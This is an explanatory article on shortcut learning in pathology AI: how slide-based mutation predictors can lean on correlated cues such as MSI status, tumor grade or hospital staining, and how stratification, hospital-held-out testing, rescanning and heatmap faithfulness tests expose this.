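Suppose that researchers train a model on BRAF results, but it learns only to recognize MSI, which it does perfectly. It gives the 150 tumors with MSI one high score and the other 850 one low score. Its sensitivity for BRAF is 75/125, or 0.60, and its specificity is 800/875, or 0.91. When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.76. That would be a good result for a mutation model, since the mean for mutations in Arslan and colleagues' study was 0.636. But all the tumors with MSI have the same score,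 as do all the tumors without it. Within either group, the scores therefore don't separate tumors that have the mutation from those that don't, and the AUC is 0.5.

The AUC of 0.76 depends on how often the two changes occur together. People with Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in DNA repair, get tumors that have MSI but rarely a BRAF mutation. Suppose a clinic sees many such families, so that only 5 of its 150 tumors with MSI have the mutation, while the numbers for tumors without MSI stay the same. The model would still recognize MSI perfectly, but its AUC for BRAF would fall to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

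### The same pattern in real tumors

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained one model to predict many genetic changes at once. In their main dataset, they trained on 731 patients from three cohorts and tested on 645 patients from two others. The AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. The changes the model predicted best tended to occur together with MSI, and its scores for them rose and fell with its MSI score.

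The paper gives the number of test patients with each combination of MSI and mutation, so one can calculate how well a perfect MSI test would have done in the model's place:

| Genetic change | Model's AUC | AUC of a perfect MSI test |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| RNF43 mutation | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KRAS mutation | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hypermutation (an unusually large number of mutations) | 0.88 | 0.95 |

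For KRAS, the calculation counts the *absence* of MSI as a positive result, because KRAS mutations were much rarer in tumors with MSI (10 percent) than in the rest (42 percent). So a laboratory that knew only a patient's MSI status could have predicted all four changes about as well as the model did, or better.

The model may still have used information other than MSI, perhaps to make up for its errors in detecting MSI. Gustav and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.70 in patients without MSI, which is weak but better than chance. Their pathologists also noticed that some high-scoring tiles from BRAF-mutated tumors showed tumor budding, in which small clusters of cancer cells break away at the tumor's edge. Budding could be a sign of the mutation itself, particularly in tumors without MSI.

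The confusion is clearer in individual cases. One tumor had MSI but no BRAF mutation, yet the model scored it 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for BRAF mutation. The tumor had many lymphocytes and areas of mucus, both typical of MSI.

The researchers also trained a version of the model without the MSI labels. The AUC for BRAF hardly changed, falling from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. Even without those labels, the appearance of MSI is still present on the slides, and recognizing it still helps a model predict the BRAF labels.

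Gustav and colleagues reasonably call this appearance "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". MSI and BRAF mutations belong to the same kind of tumor, and a model that recognizes that kind of tumor has learned some real biology. But MSI is a confounder when a doctor wants to know about BRAF specifically.

### Splitting the patients by the suspected cue

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for the same problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers and clinical features tended to occur together or exclude each other in each collection of patients. They then trained models to predict one biomarker, split the patients by a related feature, and calculated the AUC within each subgroup. A model that recognizes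 a TP53 mutation by the mutation's own effect on the tissue should still find the mutated tumors when every tumor in the group is high-grade.

The models did clearly worse in many subgroups. MSI models were less accurate among patients with the same BRAF status, as were BRAF models among patients with the same MSI status. The researchers gave reviewers figures for TP53 mutations, which appear in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study. In breast cancer, the AUC was 0.84 in all patients and about 0.73 among patients with tumors of the same grade. In endometrial cancer, it was 0.83 in all patients and 0.77 in those with high-grade tumors. In a second collection of endometrial cancers, the two figures were 0.61 and 0.53.

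The problem persisted even though these models used embeddings from TITAN, a modern foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides. Training a single model to predict all the biomarkers together did not solve it either. That model's AUC for TP53 in the second endometrial collection fell from 0.74 in all patients to 0.60 in the high-grade group.

Stratifying in this way is easy because it requires no new slides and no access to the model's internals. The results are harder to interpret than they look, for several reasons.

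A result in a small subgroup may be due to chance. With 10 mutated and 10 unmutated tumors, a model with no predictive ability will have an AUC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95 percent of cases. Dawood and colleagues addressed this with permutation tests, in which a computer shuffles the labels many times and counts how often chance alone produces a result as extreme as the real one. But a permutation test can't make a small subgroup more informative, and subgroups shrink quickly as tumors are divided by more features. Splitting the 1,000 invented tumors by MSI status, three grades and high or low mutation burden gives 12 groups, with about 10 BRAF mutations in each on average and almost none in some.

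Training on fewer patients can also account for part of a drop in performance. The breast cancer figure of about 0.73 comes from separate models, each trained only on tumors of one grade. These models had fewer patients to learn from than the model trained on all grades, so they would probably have done somewhat worse even if the original model did not rely on grade. Testing the original model on each grade separately avoids this problem.

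Stratifying can also remove legitimate evidence. Suppose that a TP53 mutation makes nuclei larger and more irregular, so pathologists give the tumor a higher grade. The high grade is then partly an effect of the mutation. Comparing only tumors of the same grade would exclude much of the mutation's effect on the tissue, and a model that had correctly learned to detect that effect would look less accurate than it is. MSI is different because a BRAF mutation can occur without it and the laboratory tests for the two separately. Whether a lower AUC within subgroups reflects a fault in the model therefore depends on what causes what, which cannot be determined from the AUCs.

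A TP53 model in the study had an AUC of 0.70 in high-grade endometrial cancers from the first collection, but only 0.36 in the second. The researchers point out that the mutation was more common in high-grade tumors in the first collection and less common in the second. But AUC does not depend on how common a mutation is, so this can't fully explain the difference. In the second collection, the features the model treated as signs of a mutation may have been more common in tumors without one, or there may have been too few high-grade tumors to give a reliable figure.

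### Comparing the model with tumor grade

A pathologist has usually graded the tumor before anyone runs a model on it, so it makes sense to ask how much of the model's accuracy the grade alone could provide. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, a press release about Dawood and colleagues' study, reports that for certain biomarkers the models were just over 80 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for grade alone. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) also reports that simple models based on grade sometimes performed nearly as well as the image models.

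To run this comparison, researchers fit a simple statistical model to information the clinic already records, such as grade, age and the tumor's position, and test it on the same patients as the image model. If the two perform about equally well, the image model may just be a more complicated way of measuring grade. This check is especially useful for claims about subvisual features, because a pathologist can see everything that goes into the grade.

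But two predictors can have similar AUCs and use quite different information. The Warwick figures do not show whether the image models had rediscovered grade or had found something else of about equal value. A better test is to give the statistical model both the grade and the image model's score, and see whether it predicts new patients better than with the grade alone. If it does, the image contains something that the grade missed. (It may still be another shortcut, such as MSI, unless MSI is also in the statistical model.)

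A model that only measures grade can still be useful, because pathologists disagree about grades and software produces the same grade every time it analyzes the same image. But its developers should describe it as a grading tool and compare it with other grading tools.

### When a correlated cue is good enough

Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, who co-wrote the study, compared predicting BRAF from MSI to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas. An indirect sign can still be quite a good guide, and both research groups think models of this kind could help decide which patients to test first.

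A laboratory that could afford to sequence only 150 of the 1,000 invented tumors would find about 19 BRAF mutations if it chose tumors at random, and 75 if it chose those the model scores highest. The model does not detect the mutation itself, but the laboratory would still find about four times as many patients who have it, each confirmed by sequencing.

The shortcut does harm if the laboratory uses the model to decide who can skip sequencing. The model would miss the 50 mutated tumors without MSI, or 40 percent of all mutated tumors. Doctors treat BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer with drugs that target the mutated protein, combined with a drug that blocks a related growth signal. Tumors with MSI often respond to immunotherapy as well, so the model would miss the patients who lack that second option.

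A high score is no basis for choosing a drug either, because half the high-scoring tumors in the example have no BRAF mutation. In their replies in the Nature Biomedical Engineering review file, the researchers give confusion between MSI and BRAF as their main clinical example because it could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

Triage can also fail even when it is used correctly. If the hospital already tests every colorectal tumor for MSI, the model adds nothing, because the laboratory could sort the tumors by the MSI result. At the clinic with many Lynch syndrome families, sequencing the 150 highest-scoring tumors would find 5 mutations, while sequencing 150 chosen at random would find about 8. A hospital that wants to use a correlated cue needs to know what the cue is and how often it occurs with the mutation among its own patients, and an overall AUC measured elsewhere provides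 neither.

### Traces of the hospital

Differences between hospitals can produce the same kind of misleading AUC even if the model detects nothing biological. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 200 slides to a study. One is a referral center where 120 of the tumors have a certain mutation, and at the other only 40 do. A model that recognized only the first hospital's staining would have an AUC of 0.71 for the mutation.

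Image models can identify very accurately which hospital a slide came from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for six types of cancer. Another network, given clinical data about the patients instead of images, had an average AUC of only 0.623 on the same task. Differences between the hospitals' patients were therefore not enough to identify the hospitals, and most of the identifying information was in the images.

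Image features from a network that was never trained on tissue can be enough to identify which institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* tested this on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70 percent accuracy. Features from a network with the same structure, but trained to recognize types of cancer in the archive, reached more than 86 percent.

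A model can still identify which hospital a slide came from after the colors are evened out, either by shifting every slide toward a common standard or by removing the color. Howard and colleagues tried several such methods, and the AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with all of them. These methods change the overall color of an image more than its fine texture, which also differs between hospitals.

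To see whether staining alone could explain such results, the researchers took slides from one hospital, where real staining differences should be small, and added an artificial staining fault to some of them. A network picked out the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 on grayscale versions of the images. These figures are similar to those for recognizing real hospitals, which suggests that the networks rely heavily on staining. Howard and colleagues note that image compression, scanners and real differences between patients may also contribute.

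### Keeping whole hospitals out of training

Recognizing a hospital is harmless if it doesn't help predict the label. To find out whether it does, researchers can test the same kind of model in two ways and compare the results. In ordinary cross-validation, they divide the patients into groups at random and test on each group in turn after training on the others, so patients from the same hospital end up in both training and test groups. In the second version, they put all patients from a hospital in the same group, so the model is tested only on hospitals whose slides weren't used to train it.

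Howard and colleagues called the second version preserved-site cross-validation. One difficulty is that hospitals differ in size and in their patients, so one group may get most of the mutations. They used an optimization program to choose the combination of hospitals that kept the groups as similar as possible. Then they tested 58 properties both ways, and the AUC was 0.069 lower on average when they kept the hospitals apart. Of the 56 properties that the networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation, they could no longer reliably predict 20. The losses were very uneven:

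| Property | Cancer | Ordinary cross-validation (AUC) | Hospitals kept apart (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

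Predictions of properties that pathologists can see on a routine slide, such as grade, generally lost little or no accuracy. MSI and BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer also remained predictable.

The BRAF result shows that keeping the training and test hospitals separate does not rule out a biological shortcut. Tumors with MSI look much the same at every hospital, so a model that detects only MSI will pass this test. The separation does rule out a hospital's own staining as the explanation for a good AUC, but it may miss a technical shortcut if hospitals in the two groups use the same scanner or stain.

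Failing the test is not conclusive either. Howard and colleagues' network lost all ability to predict RNF43 mutations in colorectal cancer when they kept the hospitals apart. Yet Gustav and colleagues' model, trained only on patients from other collections, later predicted the same mutation in the same archive with an AUC of 0.80. The slides contained information about RNF43, probably in large part through MSI, that the earlier network had not learned to use. Howard and colleagues note that accuracy for rare mutations may rise or fall by chance. Chance may explain some of the AUCs below 0.5, but these can also occur when the association between a cue and a mutation reverses from one set of hospitals to another.

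Testing on an outside collection is stricter because it also exposes traces that all hospitals in an archive share. But if the biology differs between the collections, the result can make a model look better or worse than it is. Dawood and colleagues warn that a model's AUC can rise at a new hospital because its shortcut works better there, for example if estrogen receptor status correlates more strongly with grade among the new patients.

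### Do foundation models still record the hospital?

Foundation models can still encode which hospital a slide came from, even though developers pretrain them on slides from many sources and deliberately vary the colors during training. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 tiles from five types of cancer and five medical centers. A simple classifier could identify the center from the embeddings with at least 93 percent accuracy for every model, and with 99.3 percent for Phikon-v2. Accuracy was lower for the type of cancer, at 69 to 83 percent.

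The comparison is less damning than it sounds because the two tasks are not equally difficult. The tiles showed ordinary areas of tissue, and some may have contained nothing typical of a particular cancer, whereas the stain is present in every tile. Whether the center causes errors matters more. To test this, the researchers classified each tile by its nearest neighbors, the tiles with the most similar embeddings. When the classification was wrong, they checked which center the misleading neighbors came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, for which all five centers had supplied tiles. By chance, 20 percent of the misleading neighbors would come from the same center as the tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbors did. The embeddings had placed breast tissue next to colon tissue because the same laboratory had prepared both.

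De Jong and colleagues also noticed that models that were good at identifying the cancer type tended to be good at identifying the center, and they wondered whether the first ability depended on the second. That seems unlikely in this dataset, because someone who knew only a tile's center could guess the cancer type correctly 25 percent of the time, no better than answering "breast" for every tile. A simpler explanation is that some encoders capture more information of all kinds.

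Each model's robustness index is the number of neighbors that share a tile's cancer type divided by the number that share its medical center, counted across the 50 nearest neighbors of every tile. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with an index of 1.2.

PathoROB, a later public benchmark, uses a different index that runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with those. The index is higher when a tile's neighbors share its biology rather than its medical center. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the benchmark has three datasets covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found index values from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Correcting the images' colors and then also adjusting the embeddings did not fully prevent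 the loss of accuracy between centers.

The highest published scores have since risen a little. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.892 for the encoder of the same name, developed at the company Caris Life Sciences, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2 and 0.469 for Phikon-v2. On the dataset of breast cancer metastases, scores ranged from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for HERO. The company is reporting on its own product, although the benchmark is public and the other models' scores come from published results. HERO's developers used about 575,000 slides, compared with 3.1 million for Virchow2, so the number of slides is not all that matters. They tested HERO with and without its last stage of training, but the comparison with other encoders does not show how much the choice of slides, the network's design or the training method contributed.

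Building a new encoder may not be necessary. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes training existing models further with a contrastive method. Such methods generally pull the embeddings of matching images together and push others apart. The index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and most models ended near 0.9. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed much less and fell slightly on one dataset.

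The models' ranking also seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 encoders with another measure and found similar rankings across its datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Developers can therefore use these benchmarks to choose an encoder, but not to certify a finished model, because some trace of the center remains even at an index of 0.9. How much harm that trace does depends on how strongly the label differs between centers in the training data.

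The last layers of a model can sometimes learn to ignore which center a slide came from, especially if every center contributes similar patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a model by Bustos and colleagues that uses adversarial training to do this. A second network is trained to predict the source of the image from the first network's features, and the first is trained to produce features that don't reveal it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove information about the center completely without losing biological information. If one hospital treats more aggressive cancers than another, some of the differences between their slides come from the cancer itself, and a method that removes those differences will also remove some information about the cancer.

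### Scanning and staining the same tissue again

When two hospitals' slides differ, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the patients. To isolate the effect of scanning, researchers scan the same slides on two machines, align each pair of images, run the model on both, and count how many patients would get a different result. Since the tissue and the stain are identical, only the scanning can have caused a change. EAGLE's developers have also tested that lung cancer model on rescanned slides.

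PLISM, a public collection, contains the same tissue scanned on different machines and stained in different ways. Li and colleagues used it to test how well encoders recognize a piece of tissue after such a change. One measure was the similarity of the embeddings before and after. This is not enough on its own, because an encoder that gave every tile the same embedding would get a perfect score. The other measure was therefore whether the matching tile was among the ten most similar ones in the second image:

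| Encoder | New scanner | New stain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.793 | 0.424 | 0.280 |
| Virchow2 | 0.609 | 0.306 | 0.163 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.592 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Every encoder did worse when the stain changed than when the scanner changed. Stain changes are also harder to test, because a hospital can rescan a slide in minutes, while restaining it takes laboratory work. A study that only rescans its slides therefore tests only the change that harms the encoders less.

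Most clinical tasks also don't require an encoder to find the exact tile again. An encoder might confuse two neighboring patches of the same tumor and still recognize MSI well. For a finished model, the number of patients whose result changes is more informative than any comparison of embeddings.

A model that gives the same result on every scanner can still be wrong because it relies on a biological shortcut. Rescanning a slide also can't reveal the effects of earlier steps, such as how long the tissue sat in formalin or how thickly a technician cut it.

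### Patient groups

Hospitals differ in the ancestry of their patients, so a model can predict ancestry from image features that identify the hospital. In Howard and colleagues' breast cancer data, the AUC for predicting ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507 when no hospital's slides were in both the training and test sets. The network had apparently learned which hospitals treated which patients rather than anything useful about how ancestry relates to the tissue.

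The University of Chicago was the only hospital in those data where most patients had African ancestry. The network wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from the hospital's patients of European ancestry more often in ordinary cross-validation than when the researchers kept each hospital's patients out of either the training or the test data. This would be expected if the network had associated the hospital's staining with African ancestry, but the evidence is limited because only 3 of the 20 patients had European ancestry.

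A survival model may infer a patient's ancestry from a tumor image without anyone noticing. In the United States, Black women with breast cancer have worse outcomes on average, partly because of delayed or less intensive treatment. A model trained on their survival data could learn to associate a certain hospital's staining with a poor prognosis. Its predictions would then reflect the effects of poor care but be read as describing the tumor, and a doctor who trusted them might misjudge what treatment could achieve.

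A model can also be less accurate for one group without using such a shortcut. In 2024, Vaidya and colleagues reported that models for classifying breast and lung cancers, and for predicting a mutation in brain tumors, were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Using embeddings from foundation models reduced the gaps but did not remove them. Such gaps can result from too few training examples from a group, or from differences in tumor types or in how the hospitals prepared the slides. The size of a gap does not show its cause.

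Demographics do not explain every drop in subgroup performance, however. Dawood and colleagues repeated their breast cancer analysis in 717 white patients only. The AUC for estrogen receptor status was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in patients with grade 1 tumors, so differences between ethnic groups could not have caused the drop.

The basic check is to compare sensitivity and specificity for each group separately, at the cutoff the clinic will use. Comparing AUCs alone can miss a difference between groups. If tumors from one group get consistently lower scores, perhaps because of a paler stain, the AUC in that group can be just as high, but a common cutoff will miss more of its mutations.

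Many studies have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy separately for each patient group. Of the 1,912 patients in Gustav and colleagues' seven cohorts, 1,449 were white, 82 were Black and 33 were Asian. If MSI was as common among the Black patients as in the whole study, about 18 of them had it, and missing one of those tumors would lower the sensitivity for that group by 5 to 6 percentage points.

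## Heatmaps that show where a model looked

Splitting patients by grade or keeping hospitals apart can expose a shortcut only if someone already suspects it and has the data to test for it. A pathologist can use a heatmap without suspecting a particular shortcut. It colors each part of a slide by how much that part supposedly contributed to the model's output, so the pathologist can look at the areas rated highest. Researchers use heatmaps to check that a model responds to tumor and not to artifacts, and sometimes to search for new biomarkers. But the colors can be calculated in several ways, which can produce very different heatmaps for the same slide and model.

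### Attention weights

The quickest map to make uses the attention weights, which the model has already calculated. In the earlier three-tile example, the weights were 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first tile would be bright red and the other two pale. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) point out in *xMIL* that most studies explain multiple-instance models this way.

A weight shows how much of a tile goes into the slide embedding, but not what effect the tile has on the prediction. That also depends on the final layer. Suppose the final layer calculates a score for a mutation by multiplying each number in the slide embedding z by a trained number and adding up the results. A positive score favors the mutation and a negative score counts against it. Because z is a weighted sum of tile embeddings, the score divides neatly into one part per tile:

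score = u · z = Σₖ aₖ (u · hₖ)

Here u is the list of trained numbers, aₖ is the attention weight of tile k, and u · hₖ is the evidence in that tile. If u is (−1.25, 1.25), the first tile's embedding of (0.9, 0.1) gives evidence of −1, and the other two tiles give +0.5 each. The score is then 0.79 × (−1) + 0.11 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5, or −0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.34. The first tile, which is bright red on the heatmap, pulls the score down. A pathologist who studied it to learn what the mutation looks like would be studying features that the model treats as a sign of the mutation's absence.

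Hense and colleagues demonstrated the problem on collections of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported or opposed a positive label. A collection was positive if it contained more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. They scored each kind of map on how well it gave supporting digits the highest values and opposing digits the lowest, with 1 being perfect. Random values scored 0.42, attention scored 0.45, and a method called layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.91.

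### Maps that separate evidence for and against

Relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works backward through the network, dividing the output among the units of each layer according to how much they contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₘ qₘⱼ) rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ is what unit i in the earlier layer contributed to unit j. Unit i receives a share of rⱼ in proportion to qᵢⱼ, and it adds up such shares from every unit it feeds into. For the attention step, Hense and colleagues treat the weights as fixed numbers, so a tile's contribution to the slide embedding is its own embedding multiplied by its weight. They then add up the relevance of all the numbers in a tile's embedding to get one value for the tile. In the three-tile example, the values are −0.79, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to the score of −0.68, apart from rounding. On the heatmap,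 red marks evidence for the prediction under study and blue marks evidence against it.

Gradient-based maps use the gradient, which measures how much a model's output would change if one of its inputs changed very slightly. A common version multiplies each input by its gradient. This can understate an input's importance when the output has leveled off. Suppose a model's output is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of some feature on the slide. At x = 5, the output is 0.993, but adding a little more of the feature hardly changes it, so the gradient is only 0.007. Multiplying that by 5 gives the feature a score of 0.03, even though it accounts for all of the output.

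Integrated gradients avoid this by following the input from a baseline, often zero, to its actual value:

contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for xᵢ on the straight line from b to x

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 5 is 0.199. Multiplying it by 5 gives 0.993, the whole output. This method takes more computation because the software has to calculate the gradient at many points along the line instead of once.

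Occlusion is the most direct method. The software hides a region, runs the model again and records the change:

effect of region k = score with everything − score without k

Hiding a region of an ordinary image means painting over it. In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that a black or single-color square doesn't look like real tissue, so the model may respond to the square itself. A multiple-instance model accepts any number of tiles, so the software can leave one out instead. Without the first of the three tiles, the other two get weights of 0.5 each and the score rises from −0.68 to 0.5, so the first tile's effect was −0.68 − 0.5, or −1.18. But slides in Hense and colleagues' datasets averaged about 10,000 tiles, so leaving out each in turn takes about 10,000 predictions per slide.

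A related method gives the model each tile alone and uses the resulting prediction as the tile's value. The methods give these values for the three tiles:

| Map | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Relevance propagation | −0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leaving the tile out | −1.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Tile alone | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every method except attention gives the first tile a negative value. But researchers often record the tile-alone result as a probability, which has no obvious threshold between evidence for and evidence against. Scoring tiles alone also ignores context, because it gives a tile the same value whatever else is on the slide.

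Hense and colleagues show how scoring tiles one at a time can fail, using a slide of a head and neck tumor. Some of these tumors are caused by human papillomavirus (HPV) infection, which affects prognosis and treatment. The model wrongly classified the tumor as HPV-negative, with a score close to 0, yet it scored every tile between 0.95 and 0.97 when given that tile alone. Relevance propagation produced a more useful map. It showed evidence for infection at the tumor's border and a larger area of evidence against infection inside the tumor, which explained the wrong prediction.

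### Deleting tiles to test a map

A heatmap is faithful if it highlights the parts of the image that affected the model's output. Researchers can test this without knowing anything about the tissue. They rank the tiles by their values on the map, delete the highest-ranked ones first, and run the model again after each deletion. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall faster than it does when they delete tiles in random order.

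Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) use a two-way version of the test in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. They divide the ranked tiles into 100 equal groups and delete one group at a time, first from the top of the ranking down and then, starting again with the full slide, from the bottom up. For each direction, they calculate the area under the curve of scores:

A = (f₀ + f₁ + … + f₁₀₀) / 100

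Here f₀ is the score with all the tiles and f₁₀₀ is the score with none. The test result is A for lowest-first deletion minus A for highest-first deletion. A larger difference means a more faithful map, and a random ranking gives 0 on average.

With three tiles, one can do the calculation by hand, deleting one tile at a time. Attention ranks the first tile highest. Deleting the highest-ranked tiles first gives scores of −0.68, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while deleting the lowest-ranked first gives −0.68, −0.82, −1 and 0. Subtracting the first sum from the second and dividing by 3 gives −0.94, so attention is worse than a random ranking as a guide to evidence for the mutation. Relevance propagation ranks the tiles in the opposite order and gets +0.94.

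Real slides are usually less extreme. In 2024, Hense and colleagues tested maps on correctly classified slides by deleting from the top only, so a smaller area meant a more faithful map. These are the results for models that combined tiles with a transformer, a network in which every tile can influence how the model processes the others:

| Map | Cancer in lymph nodes | HPV status | TP53 mutation |
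|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Input × gradient | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Tile alone | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Relevance propagation was clearly the most faithful. The researchers conclude that attention was unfaithful except in the simple task of finding cancer in lymph nodes, but their own figures are more favorable. For TP53, attention beat the random order by 0.30, almost as much as in the lymph nodes. This is perhaps because most of the heavily weighted tiles on a correctly classified slide support the prediction, so it matters little that attention doesn't show whether a tile counts for or against it. The HPV areas are high for every map, perhaps because only 43 of the 433 slides were positive, and deleting tissue may rarely turn a negative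 prediction into a positive one.

In a much larger comparison in 2026, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested six kinds of map in 60 settings, which covered ten datasets, two encoders and three ways of combining tiles. The models predicted yes/no labels such as HPV status and TP53 mutation, continuous measurements such as the activity of a gene, and survival in four groups of cancers. For a continuous measurement, "for" and "against" have no meaning without a reference value. For example, one model predicted a score for faulty DNA repair with an established clinical cutoff of 42, so the researchers retrained it to predict the difference from 42. Red then meant evidence for a score above the cutoff.

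For each slide, they ranked the six maps and a random one from 1 (most faithful) to 7. The tile-alone method had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient maps averaged between 4.4 and 5.9 and were often hardly better than random. Attention came closer to the leading methods on yes/no labels. In the DNA repair model, it highlighted much the same tissue as the better maps but did not show which areas raised the score and which lowered it. In a model of kidney cancer survival, it highlighted different tissue altogether.

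The group that ran the comparison had adapted relevance propagation for these models, so it is reassuring that a competing method came first overall. But no method was best in every case. Relevance propagation was best for transformers, where context matters most, and the tile-alone method was best for continuous measurements. Integrated gradients did well overall in 2026 after doing no better than random on two of the three transformer tasks above. The two studies used different encoders, which may or may not explain the change. Anyone who relies on a heatmap should therefore run the deletion test on their own model instead of choosing a method by reputation.

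One weakness of the test is that deleting tiles can produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. After enough deletions, a tumor slide may have no tumor left, and a model trained only on tumor slides has never processed such a slide. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that a slide with missing tiles is still a normal input because the model accepts any number of tiles, but this is only partly true. The test can also miss repeated patterns. If 500 tiles show the same pattern, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the prediction depends on that pattern. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the tiles with the most attention may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the remaining tiles may also be predictive. It therefore proposes measures that add tiles instead, to find how few are enough.

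In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) tried to recover HPV predictions from simplified summaries of each slide. A summary based only on the attention heatmap had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.863 for the original model. Summaries that recorded how much of each tissue type the slide contained reached 0.843 and 0.889. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 102 patients. They also don't measure the heatmap's faithfulness. A heatmap could show exactly which tiles influenced the prediction and still contain little information about HPV, because it leaves out what those tiles look like.

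### Maps at the scale of single cells

All these maps give one value to a whole tile, which may contain a hundred cells. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CytoMap, which produces more detailed maps. CytoMap works with Hireca, a foundation model that the same team pretrained on 84,968 slides from three medical centers. Like other transformer encoders, Hireca divides a tile into small squares and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. A special training step stops these lists from becoming too similar. CytoMap calculates how relevant each square is to the prediction and marks the result on the tile, at roughly the scale of a cell.

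Eight pathologists from Germany and China, four senior and four junior, compared CytoMap with an ordinary attention map and with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights broad regions. Each ranked the three maps for 25 cases by biological relevance, without knowing which method had produced which map. The cases involved either dividing cells or HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment in breast cancer. Senior pathologists ranked CytoMap first 86 percent of the time, and junior pathologists 97 percent.

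For dividing cells, this is fairly good evidence that the map highlights the right place, because pathologists can see dividing cells and know the model should detect them. A HER2 map is harder to judge because HER2 is not directly visible on a routine slide. A pathologist can see whether the map highlights tumor cells, but not whether the model used features of those cells to make its prediction.

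In a second exercise, the pathologists reviewed correct and incorrect HER2 predictions together with the antibody result. They and the researchers sorted the errors by main cause. In 46 percent, the map mixed tumor with background. In 39 percent, it highlighted tissue that was not cancer, and in the other 15 percent it highlighted the right cells, but the prediction was still wrong. The pathologists also gave the maps fairly high scores for clinical usefulness whether the prediction was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps help people understand errors. But these pathologists knew from the antibody result which predictions were wrong. In a clinic without that result, a map that seems useful either way would not reveal an error.

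### What pathologists prefer and what the model used

Preference rankings are useful for finding out whether people can read a heatmap, but only a test on the model itself can show whether the map is faithful, meaning that it highlights what the model relied on. If a program outlined tumor cells without using the prediction model, pathologists might well rank its maps first for biological relevance, although the maps would contain no information about the model. If a model relied on staining artifacts at the edge of the slide, a faithful map would highlight the edge. Pathologists would probably rank that map last, although it is the one that could stop a hospital from using a bad model.

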